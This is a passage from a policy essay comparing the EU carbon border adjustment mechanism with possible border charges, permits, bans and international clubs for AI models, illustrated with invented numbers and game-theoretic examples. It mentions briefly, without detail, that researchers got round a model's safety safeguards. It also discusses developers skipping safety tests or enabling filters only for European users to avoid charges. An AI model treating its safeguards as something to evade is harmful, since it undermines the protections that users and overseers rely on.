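The free-allowance share, f, is 97.5% in 2026. Under current law it falls to 51.5% in 2030 and to zero in 2034. Importers get the same deduction as European producers so that the two systems together never favour European goods. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) sets out this principle.

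The rules for C are recent. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that the EU recognises carbon-pricing systems in Turkey, China, India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and several other countries. An importer can deduct only what the producer actually paid, after free allowances, refunds and other compensation. The foreign system must apply to goods sold domestically as well as to exports.

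### One tonne of Indian steel

One example is a tonne of hot-rolled coil, the rolled-up sheet steel used in cars and appliances, that arrived from India in early 2026 without verified data. The default value with its mark-up makes E 4.708 tonnes. The benchmark for blast-furnace steel is 1.370, according to EUROMETAL's *EU Commission finalizes CBAM benchmarks, default values ahead of January 2026 launch*, and 97.5% of that is 1.336. The importer must pay €75.36 for each of the remaining 3.372 tonnes, or €254.13 in total, which matches Smith's figure.

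The table compares this with other cases. All of them use the first-quarter price, and the last two assume the rules for 2034 stay as they are.

| Case | Emissions (E) | Free-allowance deduction | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default value, 2026 | 4.708 | 1.336 | €254.13 |
| Verified emissions of 2.0 tonnes, 2026 | 2.000 | 1.336 | €50.06 |
| The same, after paying €10 for carbon in India | 2.000 | 1.336 | €40.06 |
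| Verified emissions of 2.0 tonnes, 2034 | 2.000 | 0 | €150.72 |
| Default value, 2034 | 5.564 | 0 | €419.30 |

Verified data cut the 2026 charge to about a fifth, in line with an industry estimate that Smith quotes. A European blast furnace with the same emissions and benchmark would also have to buy allowances for 0.664 tonnes, costing about €50. An ordinary tariff would impose a cost on the Indian mill but not on the European one.

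### Nobody has paid yet

CBAM has applied in full since 1 January 2026, after a trial period in which importers only reported their emissions. Certificates go on sale on 1 February 2027, and importers have until 30 September to hand over those they owe for 2026 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). The penalty for each missing certificate is €100, according to Mondaq.

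On 1 December 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to extend the carbon border charge to 417 products made largely of steel and aluminium, starting in 2028. They also agreed on an emergency brake that would let the EU suspend the charge for some goods. *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension* (Silva, 2026) cites an industry analyst who says the brake would be triggered when import prices have been 62% above their five-year average for six months.

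Free allowances may also last longer than planned. Neder (2026) reports in *EU ETS amendments* that the Commission's July review of the carbon market and a September draft by Peter Liese, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, would both increase them. More free allowances for European steel mean a bigger deduction for imports, which would shrink the border charge.

### How much leakage does a border charge prevent?

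The first payments are due in 2027, so there is little to measure yet. Most estimates come from models of the world economy. Economists simulate a carbon price in one group of countries and compare emissions elsewhere with and without a border charge.

Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford (2012), in *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy*, summarised 12 such models that had run the same scenarios. Average leakage was 12% without a border charge and 8% with one. Branger and Quirion (2014) pooled 310 estimates from 25 studies in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* Their averages were 14% and 6%, with wide ranges: typically 5–25% without a charge and −5–15% with one. (A negative rate means that emissions abroad fell as well.)

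A border charge can't prevent all leakage, because some of it doesn't involve imports. When Europeans burn less coal and oil, those fuels get cheaper and people elsewhere burn more. Something similar may happen with AI, and a charge on imported AI wouldn't prevent it. If strict rules led European and American developers to train fewer models, they would need fewer chips, and developers elsewhere could buy chips for less.

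Studies of real data have, on the whole, found less leakage. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) found that binding targets under the Kyoto climate treaty raised the carbon embedded in imports to countries with targets from countries without them by about 8%. But *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no sign in European manufacturing trade that the EU carbon market caused leakage. *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2022) examined where 1,122 multinational companies produced their emissions between 2007 and 2014 and found no shift away from Europe.

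These results are reassuring about the past, but European industry then had plenty of free allowances, and the carbon price was below €20 for most of the period. They are weak evidence of what would happen at a price of €75 with no free allowances. The evidence on AI developers is limited in the same way. Safety rules have not led developers to relocate, but developers have hardly faced strict ones.

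Even in the models, average carbon leakage is far below 100%. If those averages are about right, a carbon price in one region achieves most of its intended effect without a border charge. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, so it is unclear whether an AI border charge would be worth the trouble.

### Have other countries put a price on carbon?

A border charge gives foreign governments a reason to tax carbon themselves. If India collected €50 on the tonne of steel with verified emissions, its exporter would pay the same total and the €50 would stay in India.

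In some cases, the timing is consistent with EU influence. Turkey is the second-largest exporter of covered goods to the EU by weight, according to Oral, and passed a law to create a carbon market in July 2025. India has also been setting up a carbon market, and China extended its own to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. But South Korea's market opened in 2015 and China's in 2021, before the EU adopted CBAM in 2023. These governments also have domestic reasons to cut emissions, so the timing alone can't show how much the EU influenced them.

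The incentive is weakened because the foreign carbon price must apply to domestic sales too. By Neder's figures, China's covered exports of flat steel to the EU are only 0.8% of its production. To collect the carbon charge on one exported tonne itself, rather than leave it to the EU, China would have to charge for the carbon from about 124 other tonnes. So far, China's carbon market gives steelmakers mostly free allowances, so they pay little, and Neder expects the deduction from the EU charge on Chinese goods to be very small.

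Britain has copied the EU's border charge, and its version starts in January 2027. Britain's illustrative rates imply a much lower cost than the EU's (Silva, 2026, *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027*). Britain will exempt EU goods from the start, and the EU plans to exempt British goods a year later if its legislators agree (Silva, 2026, *Free allocation alignment underpins UK-EU mutual CBAM accord*). These exemptions cover whole countries, as would the certificates that Trager and colleagues want for AI. An AI charge could likewise exempt developers from certified countries.

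### Exports, finished goods and clean steel

CBAM charges for the carbon in steel imported into Europe but gives no refund on exports. Once free allowances end, a European mill that emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel will pay about €150 in carbon costs on each tonne it sells to Egypt, while an Indian competitor may pay none. Branger and Quirion found that refunds to exporters were among the features that reduced leakage most, but a refund could break trade rules on subsidies. A charge on imported AI would likewise give European developers no relief on their sales abroad.

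An importer also pays the charge on sheet steel but not on a machine made from the same steel, which gives a European machine-builder a reason to move its factory abroad. The December agreement is meant to reduce this problem by extending the charge to some finished goods. A product qualifies if carbon-related costs are at least 5% of its total cost, imports are at least 10% of its EU market and making it causes at least 150,000 tonnes of emissions, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). The extension would raise the yearly value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion. Makers of cars and farm machinery asked for a slower start because they have suppliers at several levels and can't get reliable emissions data from all of them. Without that data, they would have to use the default values and might pay too much. Buyers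 of AI-written software would have at least as much trouble getting reliable data from their suppliers.

The third gap is the most damaging for the climate. An exporter can sell its cleanest steel to Europe and its dirtiest steel to everyone else, a practice known as resource shuffling. Neder estimates what this would be worth to China in 2034:

| | Yearly CBAM charges | Net cost to Chinese exporters |
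|---|---|---|
| Exports have China's average emissions | €1,385 million | €935 million |
| China sends its cleanest products to the EU | €303 million | −€147 million |

The net cost to Chinese exporters is lower than the charges because European steel prices will rise as European producers lose their free allowances. Exporters with clean enough products would gain from CBAM. China could easily send Europe cleaner steel because it sells so little of its steel there. One low-carbon plant in Zhanjiang could supply almost all of those exports if it mixed in 50% scrap. But China's emissions wouldn't fall if it only redirected its cleaner steel to Europe and sold the rest elsewhere.

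The December agreement gives the Commission stronger powers against harmful shuffling, but abuse will be hard to prove because it is normal business for a mill to send its cleanest steel to the customers who pay most for it. The EU could instead charge all Chinese steel based on the country's average emissions, but then a single mill would gain nothing by becoming cleaner.

AI developers could shuffle their products even more easily. A company with one tested model and four untested ones could avoid the charge by offering only the tested one in Europe, without changing anything elsewhere. It could do the same by switching on a filter only for European users. To prevent this, the charge would have to depend on how the developer treats all its models or on how its country regulates them. Basing it on the country's rules would bring back the problem of punishing careful companies for their government's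 failings.

### Is there anything to count?

The carbon formula works because emissions are fairly easy to count. A steelworks can calculate them from the fuel and ore it uses. A tonne of emissions from one factory does as much harm as a tonne from another, so officials can add them up. Emissions also rise roughly in line with output, so an importer can assign a share of them to each tonne of steel.

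AI risk can't be counted this way. It has no unit, and the result of a test for dangerous abilities depends on how hard the testers try. Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards before Amazon's researchers got round them. The risks from different models also can't simply be added together, because the first model that can help design a pathogen may create most of the danger and a second with the same ability may add little. Risk doesn't grow in line with sales either. Northlight's chatbot could draft ten million harmless letters for the bank in Frankfurt and then help one person build a weapon. Thieves who are able to copy its weights can do so however many customers it has.

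Most terms in the carbon formula therefore have no close equivalent.

| Term | Steel | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions (E) | Tonnes, from factory records | No agreed unit |
| Default value | A country's average, plus a mark-up | A presumption that an untested model is dangerous |
| Benchmark (B) | The cleanest tenth of plants | Perhaps the practices of the most careful developers |
| Price (P) | Set at allowance auctions | No market to set one |
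| Paid at home (C) | Carbon taxes and allowances | Fees paid or tests completed at home |

The default value is the part of the carbon border charge that would transfer best to AI. It puts the burden of proof on the producer, who can accept a high figure or pay to show that a lower one is correct. Regulators could likewise assign a default value to a model whose developer refuses to have it tested, without access to the developer's computers. They would still need a basis for setting that value, whereas the Commission could base India's on real steelworks.

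Even for steel, setting the benchmarks involves some judgement. Iron made with natural gas would originally have shared a benchmark with iron from blast furnaces. Its deduction would have exceeded its emissions for the first few years, so importers would have owed nothing, while steel from recycled scrap, which is cleaner, would have faced a charge. The Commission created a separate benchmark to avoid this. For hot-rolled coil made with natural gas, the benchmark fell from 1.033 in a leaked November draft to 0.481 in the final version, which can add up to €41 per tonne to the charge. These choices matter this much even though carbon dioxide can be measured chemically, so a scale of AI risk would give lobbyists far more to argue over.

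### Compute, tests or revenue

A charge could instead use a measurable proxy for risk, such as the computing power used to train the model, the cost of the tests its developer avoided or the revenue the model earns in the regulated market.

Northlight makes €6 million of its €300 million turnover in Europe, or 2%. Suppose training its model took 10²⁵ operations, the tests European rules require would cost €2 million, and guarding the weights to the required standard would cost €8 million. The rates in the table are also invented.

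| Base of the charge | Rate | Northlight owes | How it could pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, in full | €1 million per 10²⁴ operations | €10 million | Train with less compute |
| Training compute, in proportion to European sales | The same, on 2% of the compute | €200,000 | Train with less compute, or sell less in Europe |
| Cost of the safety measures avoided | 100% | €10 million | Take the measures |
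| European revenue | 5% | €300,000 | Sell less in Europe |

Training compute is the easiest of these to tie to the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as relatively easy to measure but "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". Under a charge based on compute, a developer that tested its model thoroughly would owe as much as one that did no tests, unless the charge included a discount for safety. The charge would also encourage distillation, which takes less compute. Regulators could count the original model's compute as well, as CBAM counts emissions from a product's ingredients, but only if they knew which model had been distilled.

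A border charge is also harder to apply to AI than to steel, because each tonne of steel causes its own emissions, while a developer trains a model once and sells it to all its customers. If the EU charged for the whole training run, Northlight would owe more than it earns from European sales and would leave the EU market. Northlight would pay a charge for Europe's share alone, but that would be €200,000, too little to change how a company with a turnover of €300 million trains its models.

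Basing the charge on avoided costs best fits the definition of a border adjustment, because European developers pay those costs. It is also the only option in the table that rewards safety directly. But officials would have to estimate the cost of tests that never took place, at a company they can't inspect. Estimates of compliance costs under the draft AI Act ranged from 6% to 17% of development costs, so the charge could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

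A charge that only matched the cost of the tests would also be too low, because testing takes time. A developer that earns €1 billion a year in Europe would delay €250 million in sales if it waited three months for results. It would rather pay a €10 million charge and launch at once than spend €10 million on tests and wait. European developers would face fairer competition on cost, but the model would still be untested.

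A charge on revenue would be the simplest to collect, and several European countries already tax the revenue of large digital companies. But revenue has almost no connection with how dangerous an AI system is. The developer of a successful medical tool would owe millions, while the developer of a free open-weight model with no safeguards would owe nothing. Exempting developers that pass the required tests would help, because the charge would then work as a fee for skipping the tests. It would still be lowest for the free services that regulators find hardest to reach.

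### Permits to train a model

In February 2026, Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposed a permit system that combines compute with a measure of safety. Regulators would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute that developers may use for them in a given period. Developers would need tradable permits for the compute they used. An independent evaluation would give each developer a risk multiplier, so that one with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same training run.

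Suppose permits cost €1 million per 10²⁴ operations and two developers each plan a run of 10²⁵. One has a multiplier of 0.5 and pays €5 million. The other has weaker safeguards and a multiplier of 2, so it pays €20 million. It could save €15 million on this run alone by matching its rival's safeguards, enough to hire quite a few security engineers.

Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split their work into runs too small to need permits. He spends less time on the multiplier, which is harder because it turns an evaluator's opinion into a number worth millions. It therefore requires the same measure of risk that made the simpler charges difficult.

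The scheme isn't a border charge, because it covers developers under the regulator's authority and has no rule for imported models. Adding one would take several steps. A foreign developer would have to buy permits for a model before selling it in the regulated market. It would deduct any permits it had bought at home, and if it refused an evaluation, it would get a high default multiplier. The regulator would also have to decide whether foreign training runs counted towards the cap. If they did, foreign companies could use up the permits that local developers needed. If they didn't, the cap would limit only local developers, and risky projects could move abroad, which is the leakage the charge was supposed to stop. (A separate proposal, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), would use permits to make AI more efficient and sustainable, which is a different aim.)

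Christoph points out that regulators first issued too many permits in the EU's carbon market and the price collapsed, but they later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have now fallen by about 47%. He concludes that imperfect pricing is better than none. That is a good argument for carbon, where a lower cap later can make up for extra emissions now. But if regulators issued too many permits for AI and someone released a very dangerous open-weight model, tightening the cap afterwards wouldn't undo the release.

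### Why customs can't see a chatbot

CBAM relies on ordinary customs work. A shipment of steel has a product code, a weight and an importer who signs a declaration, and an officer can open the container. CBAM also covers electricity, but it enters through a limited number of metered cables.

A hosted model's answer arrives as encrypted internet traffic, without a weight, a product code or a declaration. Customs officers couldn't tell it from a video call. It may not cross a border at all, because Northlight could run its model on rented servers in Frankfurt. In that case the only thing to enter the EU would be a file containing the weights, and it would enter once. The reverse can also happen: a French developer might answer French customers from a data centre in Virginia. The location of the servers therefore doesn't show whether a service is foreign. (Whether governments may put customs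 duties on digital transmissions at all is a separate dispute in trade law.)

Tax offices are better placed to collect the money. The EU already makes foreign companies that sell digital services to consumers pay value added tax where the customer lives. When the customer is a business, the business reports the tax itself. The bank in Frankfurt could declare an AI charge on Northlight's invoices in the same way, and auditors could check the bank's books.

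The invoice would show how much the bank paid, but not how Northlight trained the model or whether anyone had tested it. Revenue is therefore the only base that officials could check without the developer's help. To check compute or avoided tests, they would depend on Northlight's records in Toronto or a certificate from Canadian inspectors. Users of a free chatbot receive no invoices, so they would have nothing to declare.

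### When to charge and when to ban

A charge suits harms that are small, frequent and easy to count. If a chatbot gave bad consumer advice in one of every thousand conversations, and each mistake cost someone €20, ten million conversations would cause €200,000 of harm. A charge of two cents per conversation would make the developer bear that cost. If the developer halved the error rate, the charge could fall to one cent. The money could compensate the people who lost out. If officials set the charge too high or too low, they could correct it the following year.

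A charge equal to the expected harm works badly for a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone cause €1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is €100 million a year, which a developer with €5 billion of European profit could pay without making the model any safer. After ten years the government would have collected €1 billion, a thousandth of what it would need if the catastrophe happened, and money is a poor remedy for mass deaths in any case.

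The probability is also a guess. At 1 in 1,000 the correct charge would be €1 billion, and at 1 in 100,000 it would be €10 million. Today's tests probably can't distinguish these cases. A ban needs less precision, because officials only have to decide whether the danger is above the level they will accept. For a risk like this, all three probabilities might be above that level.

The economist Martin Weitzman made the general version of this argument in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). When officials are unsure what compliance costs, a price works better if each extra unit of pollution does about the same harm, and a fixed limit works better if harm rises steeply beyond some point. A limit makes more sense for AI models that can design a pathogen, because one more such model might make an enormous difference, while one more tonne of carbon dioxide makes almost no difference to the climate.

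A ban takes a useful product away from everyone in the country and does nothing about the same model's use elsewhere. It also needs a clear line between what is allowed and what isn't. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* advises against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, even though compute is easy to measure. It is better to use compute to choose which models to examine, and then use the results to decide whether those models may be sold.

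The best argument for a charge on dangerous models is political. Few governments would ban American AI, but some might be willing to charge for it. A modest charge that the EU collected could do more good than a ban it never enforced, especially if the money paid for inspectors. A 5 per cent charge on €20 billion of AI sales would raise €1 billion, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July. The danger is that payment comes to look like permission, and that finance ministries get used to the income.

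A government could limit that danger by making the charge temporary, so that a developer couldn't keep paying indefinitely to avoid testing. The developer of an untested model might pay 5% of the model's local revenue for the first three months and 20% for the next three, and then lose market access for the model if it still refused the tests. Six months would be too long for a model that officials already had good reason to think could help someone make a biological weapon, so they would need to be able to block it from the first day.

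## Formal models of when access conditions stop leakage

Whether a government charges for untested AI models or blocks them, the world becomes safer only if harm falls more at home than it rises abroad. The simplest formal model of this condition needs four quantities, and all the numbers used in it below are invented.

### What an access condition adds

Suppose a country's safety rules cut the harm from its own developers by H. A share x of that harm reappears abroad, so x is the leakage rate. The country then adds an access condition, which prevents a share q of the leakage. The condition also persuades some foreign developers to follow the rules everywhere they sell, which cuts harm by a further G. The worldwide gain is:

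H × (1 − x(1 − q)) + G

The table sets H at 100.

| Case | x | q | G | Worldwide gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access condition | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Strong condition | 0.3 | 0.8 | 20 | 114 |
| Weak condition | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 76 |
| Weak condition that makes foreign developers more careless | 0.3 | 0.2 | −10 | 66 |
| Very high leakage, no condition | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Very high leakage, strong condition | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 76 |

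If leakage is 30%, a condition that stopped all of it would add only 30. G has no such limit, because foreign developers may cause far more harm than the country's own developers did. A government that faces modest leakage may therefore gain more by changing how foreign developers work than by catching every evasion. This favors process rules, which developers tend to follow everywhere or not at all.

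G can also be negative, because a developer shut out of a strict market no longer has a commercial reason to meet that market's standard and may drop precautions it took for customers there. The condition then helps only if the leakage harm it prevents, q × x × H, exceeds the extra harm. If the extra harm is 10 and leakage is 30%, q must exceed one third.

A q of one third may be hard to reach. If half of the leaking activity depends on sales in the regulated market and officials detect 40% of that half, q is only 0.2. To reach 0.8, both figures would have to be about 90%. Officials can improve detection by hiring inspectors, but they can do little about a foreign developer that relies on customers in third countries or gives its weights away.

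### One careless developer can outweigh nine careful ones

The equation adds harms together, which makes sense for small, frequent mistakes but can mislead when the danger is a single catastrophe. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The table compares this with the case where strict rules cut most developers' risk to 0.1%.

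| Yearly risk of each developer | At least one disaster in a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Nine at 0.1%, one at 1% | 1.9% | 17% |
| Nine at 0.1%, one at 5% | 5.9% | 45% |
| Ten at 0.1% | 1.0% | 10% |

In both middle rows, a regulator could truthfully report that 90% of developers comply, though the yearly risk is three times as high in one as in the other. If the escaping developer's own risk rose to about 8.7%, the world's yearly risk would return to its original level.

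There are reasons to expect that developer's risk to rise. It may gain customers who don't want to wait for a tested model, and the extra revenue would let it train larger models without making it any more careful. The developer most willing to accept danger may also be the one most willing to give up the regulated market. Even an access condition with a q of 0.8 would leave most of the danger in place if the remaining fifth of the leakage included the world's most dangerous developer.

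The assumption of independence is doubtful. If all ten developers used the same flawed training method, their disasters would tend to happen together. In the extreme case, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1%, but all ten might then happen at once. Thieves could also copy a careful developer's weights and run them carelessly. In either case, someone still has to restrain the worst developer. Its home government is in the best position to do that, but may have little reason to.

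### Why each government does too little alone

A government that tightens its safety rules pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to people in other countries. Economists have studied the same problem in climate policy for decades. William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) starts with countries that each maximise their own welfare. A country's welfare is its output minus its spending on emissions cuts and the damage it suffers from global emissions. Spending rises with the square of the cut, so each further cut costs more than the last.

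A country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage per tonne multiplied by its own share of the world economy. If a tonne does $50 of damage, a country with a fifth of the world economy sets a price of $10. With ten equal countries, the average price is a tenth of what it should be. Nordhaus finds that it would be about 12% of that level given countries' actual sizes.

Safety rules for AI would be similarly weak if the harm spread across countries in proportion to their economies. But a failed model could hurt its developer's own country first, which would give that country more reason to act than it has with carbon.

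Agreements between governments to do more together tend to stay small. A version of Nordhaus's model with safety in place of carbon shows why. The model has ten identical countries. Each unit of safety effort by any country is worth 1 to every country, and a country's cost is half the square of its own effort. A country acting alone makes an effort of 1. A coalition counts the benefit to all its members, so in a coalition of four each member makes an effort of 4.

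| Members | Payoff to a member that stays | Payoff if it leaves | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 22 | 29.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | 31.5 |

If all ten cooperate, each gets 50, more than five times the 9.5 it would get if none did. But a country that left would get 81.5, because it would save nearly all its costs while the other nine still made an effort of 9 each. Coalitions of four or more are therefore unstable. Nordhaus reports the same result for carbon, where only coalitions of two or three identical countries are stable, however many countries there are. If ten countries form five pairs, the average carbon price doubles, but only to a fifth of the efficient level.

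### Penalties for staying outside

In the coalition of ten, a penalty of more than 31.5 for leaving would keep everyone in. Nordhaus distinguishes two kinds of penalty. A country can stop making an effort because another has stopped, which punishes the offender but also gives up the safety the agreement was meant to provide. Or it can impose a penalty unrelated to the agreement's subject, such as a duty on the exports of a country that kills whales. Nordhaus calls this second kind an external penalty, and it includes an access condition imposed on a whole country.

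The economist Scott Barrett had already modelled trade sanctions of this kind in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (1997). In his model, governments decide how much to contribute to a global public good, which benefits every country whether or not it contributes. Their countries trade in segmented markets, meaning that a firm decides separately how much to sell in each one. Without sanctions, governments contribute too little. If members of an agreement can credibly threaten to restrict trade with outsiders, they may be able to sustain full cooperation without ever having to carry out the threat.

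The result depends on a minimum participation clause, under which the treaty takes effect only after enough countries have joined. If only two small countries out of ten refused to trade with the rest, they would hurt themselves most, so nobody would take their threat seriously. With eight countries refusing, the two left out would have the most to lose. The clause lets a government sign early without the risk of being bound by the treaty with only one other member.

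Nordhaus models a club of countries that share a standard and treat outsiders worse in trade. Members agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a ton, and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The founders design the rules to attract as many countries as possible, and each country then decides whether to join. With no tariff, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little. A relatively low tariff produces high participation as long as the target carbon price is no more than $50 a ton.

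The ten-country example shows why ambition matters so much. If the club requires an effort of t, a country that joins is worse off by (t − 1)²/2 than one that stays out and makes an effort of 1. Suppose each percentage point of tariff makes an outsider worse off by 2 once the other nine countries are members.

| Tariff | Cost of staying outside | Highest effort the last country will accept |
|---|---|---|
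| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 2 | 3 |
| 4% | 8 | 5 |
| 9% | 18 | 7 |
| 20.25% | 40.5 | 10 |

A tariff nine times as high supports a standard only a little more than twice as demanding. A small penalty could probably get many countries to report AI incidents, but a club would need a much larger one to make them hold back their best models for months.

Nordhaus's tariff applies to all goods from a non-member, regardless of how much carbon was released in making them. An AI club with the same penalty would avoid the problem that makes jurisdictional certification so hard to enforce, because it would not need to trace which model wrote a Vietnamese program or helped design a brake. However, toymakers and farmers would face tariffs because their government failed to regulate AI, and trade law may not allow such a penalty.

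One of Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club is that members can exclude or penalise outsiders at low cost to themselves. A tariff meets this condition fairly well because members collect the revenue, but a ban on foreign AI meets it badly when outsiders make the best models, since members lose access to them.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommended splitting the climate problem into separate but linked agreements, each covering one kind of gas. Governments could split AI safety in the same way, starting with an agreement on protecting model weights before settling how to test for loss of control.

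*Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models whether the threat of an embargo would bring every country into an agreement. Its two groups of countries differ in how much fuel they use and how much they suffer from pollution. The threat sometimes stabilised an agreement that would otherwise have collapsed. Under other parameter values it was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending partly on how different the two groups were. Countries differ at least as much in AI, where two countries have most of the leading developers and nearly all the others are customers.

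Both climate models also assume that each tonne of emissions does about the same damage, so a club that covers 90% of emissions deals with roughly 90% of the problem. A club that covers nine of ten AI developers may deal with far less than 90% of the risk, as the earlier figures for a single escaping developer showed. Nordhaus would count high participation as success, but a club meant to prevent AI disasters also has to include the developers most likely to cause one.

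### How a club tips or stalls

Whether a club gets those members depends on who has already joined. Suppose adopting the rules costs a country 4, and access to the club's market is worth 10 times the club's share of the world market. A country then joins only if the club's share is above 40%, where access is worth more than 4. If all countries face the same costs and benefits, a club that starts with 35% of the market never grows, while one that starts with 45% eventually includes every country.

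Countries with different costs join at different points. In the next example, the founders adopt the rules for their own safety, and the others join only for market access.

| Country | Share of world market | Cost of joining | Joins when the club's share exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 25% | – | – |
| A | 10% | 2 | 20% |
| B | 15% | 3 | 30% |
| C | 20% | 4 | 40% |
| D | 30% | 8 | 80% |

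A joins at once, bringing the club to 35%. That is enough for B to join, which raises it to 50%, and C then raises it to 70%. D stays out. If B's cost were 4 instead of 3, A would still join, but 35% would not be enough for B or C, and the club would stop at half the size it reached in the first case. A small change in one medium-sized country's politics can therefore determine how large the club becomes.

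Barrett's minimum participation clause would solve that problem. B and C would each join if the other did, because each would then face a club with at least 50% of the market. They could both sign a treaty that takes effect only when its members have 60%. It would not take effect if only one of them signed, so neither would risk joining alone.

The clause wouldn't persuade D to join, because D would gain 7 from access to everyone else's market but lose 8 by joining. If the most reckless developer works in D, the club has won over three countries but not the one it most needed. The club could narrow its rules until D would lose less than 7 by joining, or offer something besides access, such as chips or shared research.

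The EU alone would be a small club. Siegmann and Anderljung cited estimates that it makes up about 15% to 22% of the world AI market, so access in this example would be worth between 1.5 and 2.2. Only countries that found the rules little burden would join for that, and Norway, whose technology companies want easy access to EU customers, may be one of them. Access is also worth nothing to a country that sells neither AI nor products made with it.

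Instead of staying out, D could form a rival club with different rules, with each club refusing the other's products. If A joined the founders, it would then lose access to D's market, worth 3. This raises A's cost of joining from 2 to 5, so A would join only if the founders' club had more than 50% of the market, and it has 25%. B's threshold rises from 30% to 60%. Nobody joins the founders, whose club would have reached 70% if D had stayed out.

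Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects a similar tension between letting countries' standards differ, which developers can exploit, and having each country insist on its own rules, which breaks up the world market. Governments may respond by harmonising rules within clubs of countries with similar interests, but Lancieri predicts that conflicting interests and high stakes will push them towards isolation instead. The article supports this with historical examples from competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing. Those fields are a useful guide to how governments bargain, though none involved a danger that a single outsider could impose on everyone.

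### Lobbying at home

A government negotiates with companies and voters at home while it negotiates with other governments. Political scientists call this a two-level game. How much the government stands to lose by joining therefore depends partly on who lobbies harder.

For example, joining might cost a country 4 in total, of which companies that sell only at home bear 3 and exporters bear 1. Exporters also get all the benefit of access. A government that weighs both groups equally joins when the club's share of the market passes 40%. If exporters have better lobbyists and the government gives their interests 1.5 times the weight, the threshold falls to 30%. If domestic companies have that advantage instead, it rises to 55%. A shift in lobbying power could therefore gain this member for a club with 35% of the market, or lose it for a club with 50%, even if the club's rules stayed the same.

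Norway's technology associations sided with exporters in supporting the EU's AI law. Companies in a country with a large domestic market need foreign customers less, so industry there may oppose adopting such rules. American developers earn a great deal abroad, but they may think their government can win them access by pressuring the club, which would cost them less than adopting its rules.

Lancieri also argues that companies sometimes try to capture the rules. A large developer that already runs expensive tests could support the country joining a club whose standard required those same tests. Smaller rivals would then face the same testing costs with less revenue to cover them. The country would join sooner, but the standard might reflect the developer's existing practices more than safety.

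### Why racing developers may want common rules

Developers can have a better reason to support rules. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to win, and safety, which makes disaster less likely but slows it down. When more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger part into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

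When there are enough companies, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. An invented example with five companies shows why. If one company stays out, the other four still race, with a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which all five companies lose 30. The company that stayed out therefore expects to lose 12. If it enters, the chance of catastrophe rises to 42%, but it gets a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 10 if there is no catastrophe, so its expected loss falls to 11.4. All five enter, though each would have been better off if none had.

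Companies in this position could gain from a rule that slowed them all down. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports Bueno de Mesquita's view that companies may ask for regulation out of self-interest as well as public spirit. His view explains the requests for regulation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind better than the idea that they are bluffing does. The companies may also want to burden smaller competitors, because in the model the race also becomes safer with fewer companies.

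A rule that slows only some AI developers is less attractive, because those that obey it fall behind and still suffer if someone else causes a catastrophe. Developers who want common constraints therefore have a reason to want them to cover foreign rivals, and an access condition is one way to do that.

Models of the AI race, including the three below, seem not to cover what happens when a large market refuses to buy from developers that cut corners. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider mergers, limits on resources, ways for companies to commit themselves to caution, and a careful public developer. RAND, an American research organisation, has built a mathematical model for comparing national strategies in the race to AGI. The openness model by Mladenovic and colleagues leaves out revenue.

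A rough example suggests what such a model would need to include. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of winning a prize of 100 if it does safety work and a 30% chance if it skips it. Its expected payoff is 20 with safety work and 30 without. Now suppose a club with 40% of the world market refuses models from developers that skip safety work. If the prize consists entirely of sales, skipping the work is worth only 30% of 60, or 18, so the developer does it.

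But if half of the prize is military power, or a lead in building the next generation of AI, the club can take away only 20 of the 100. Haste is then worth 24, and the developer still prefers it. Access conditions work on developers who want customers, so the more a developer or its government values AGI for other reasons, the larger the club has to be. In this sketch, no club could deter a developer if sales made up less than a third of the prize.

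### Amodei's waiting period

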